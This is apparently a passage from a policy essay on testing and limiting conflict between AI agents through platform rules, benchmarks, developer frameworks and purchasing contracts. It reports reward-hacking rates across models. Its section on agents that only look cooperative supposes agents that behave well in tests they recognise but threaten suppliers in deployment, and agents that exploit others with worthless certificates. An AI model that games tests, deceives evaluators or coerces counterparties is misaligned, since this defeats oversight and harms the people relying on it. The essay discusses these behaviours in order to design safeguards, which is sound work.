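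A platform operator that wants to exclude agents likely to make threats has to measure how often they make them, and could refuse entry to a model that fails. The result would then have consequences even if the developer's framework never mentioned it. For conflicts between different companies' agents, getting platforms to use these evaluations looks like a better first aim for advocates than a framework threshold. Frameworks are better suited to conflicts between copies of a model that one developer controls.

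Public scores could put some pressure on developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan has begun publishing results from 17 benchmarks. Rates of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task) in its tests ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The examples iAfrica names don't include conflict between agents, so advocates could offer Gray Swan a benchmark for it.

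### Agents that only look cooperative

If a good score helps a company sell its agents, the company has a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. An agent might behave well in tests it can recognise and still threaten a supplier when a large contract is at stake. Customers and other agents could then be worse off than before the test existed, because they would trust the agent more.

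In an experiment that Tewolde describes, researchers told agents how similar they were to their partners. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or an arbitrary one. If agents treat certificates of cooperativeness in the same way, a dishonest agent with a worthless certificate could exploit the others.

Testers can reduce the risk of false reassurance, but not eliminate it, by using realistic tasks, changing them often and checking test results against incidents after release. thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that determined people can game any reasonable rule, so developers also need a strong safety culture. He was responding to David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches before resigning in protest. On this view, rules still matter,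 but a conflict threshold would achieve little at a company whose staff treated it as an obstacle to a launch.

### Commitments that developers can relax

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is a good reason not to spend years campaigning for a single line in a framework. A company could add a conflict threshold when its models pass easily and revise it when they don't. California's law makes large developers follow their published frameworks, but it doesn't stop them from changing those frameworks.

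The legal risk that discourages voluntary commitments may also have grown. California sued OpenAI shortly before the company announced its agreements with the four evaluators. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

Advocates should therefore look for commitments that someone other than the developer can enforce, such as those in purchasing contracts. Nugteren wants the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency to write templates that help buyers specify how agents must identify themselves, coordinate safely and keep records. A hospital group could require its supplier to test whether each new version of a purchasing agent makes threats or breaks agreements, and to keep the old version running if the new one fails. The developer could still relax its own framework, but it would need the hospital group's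 consent to change the contract.
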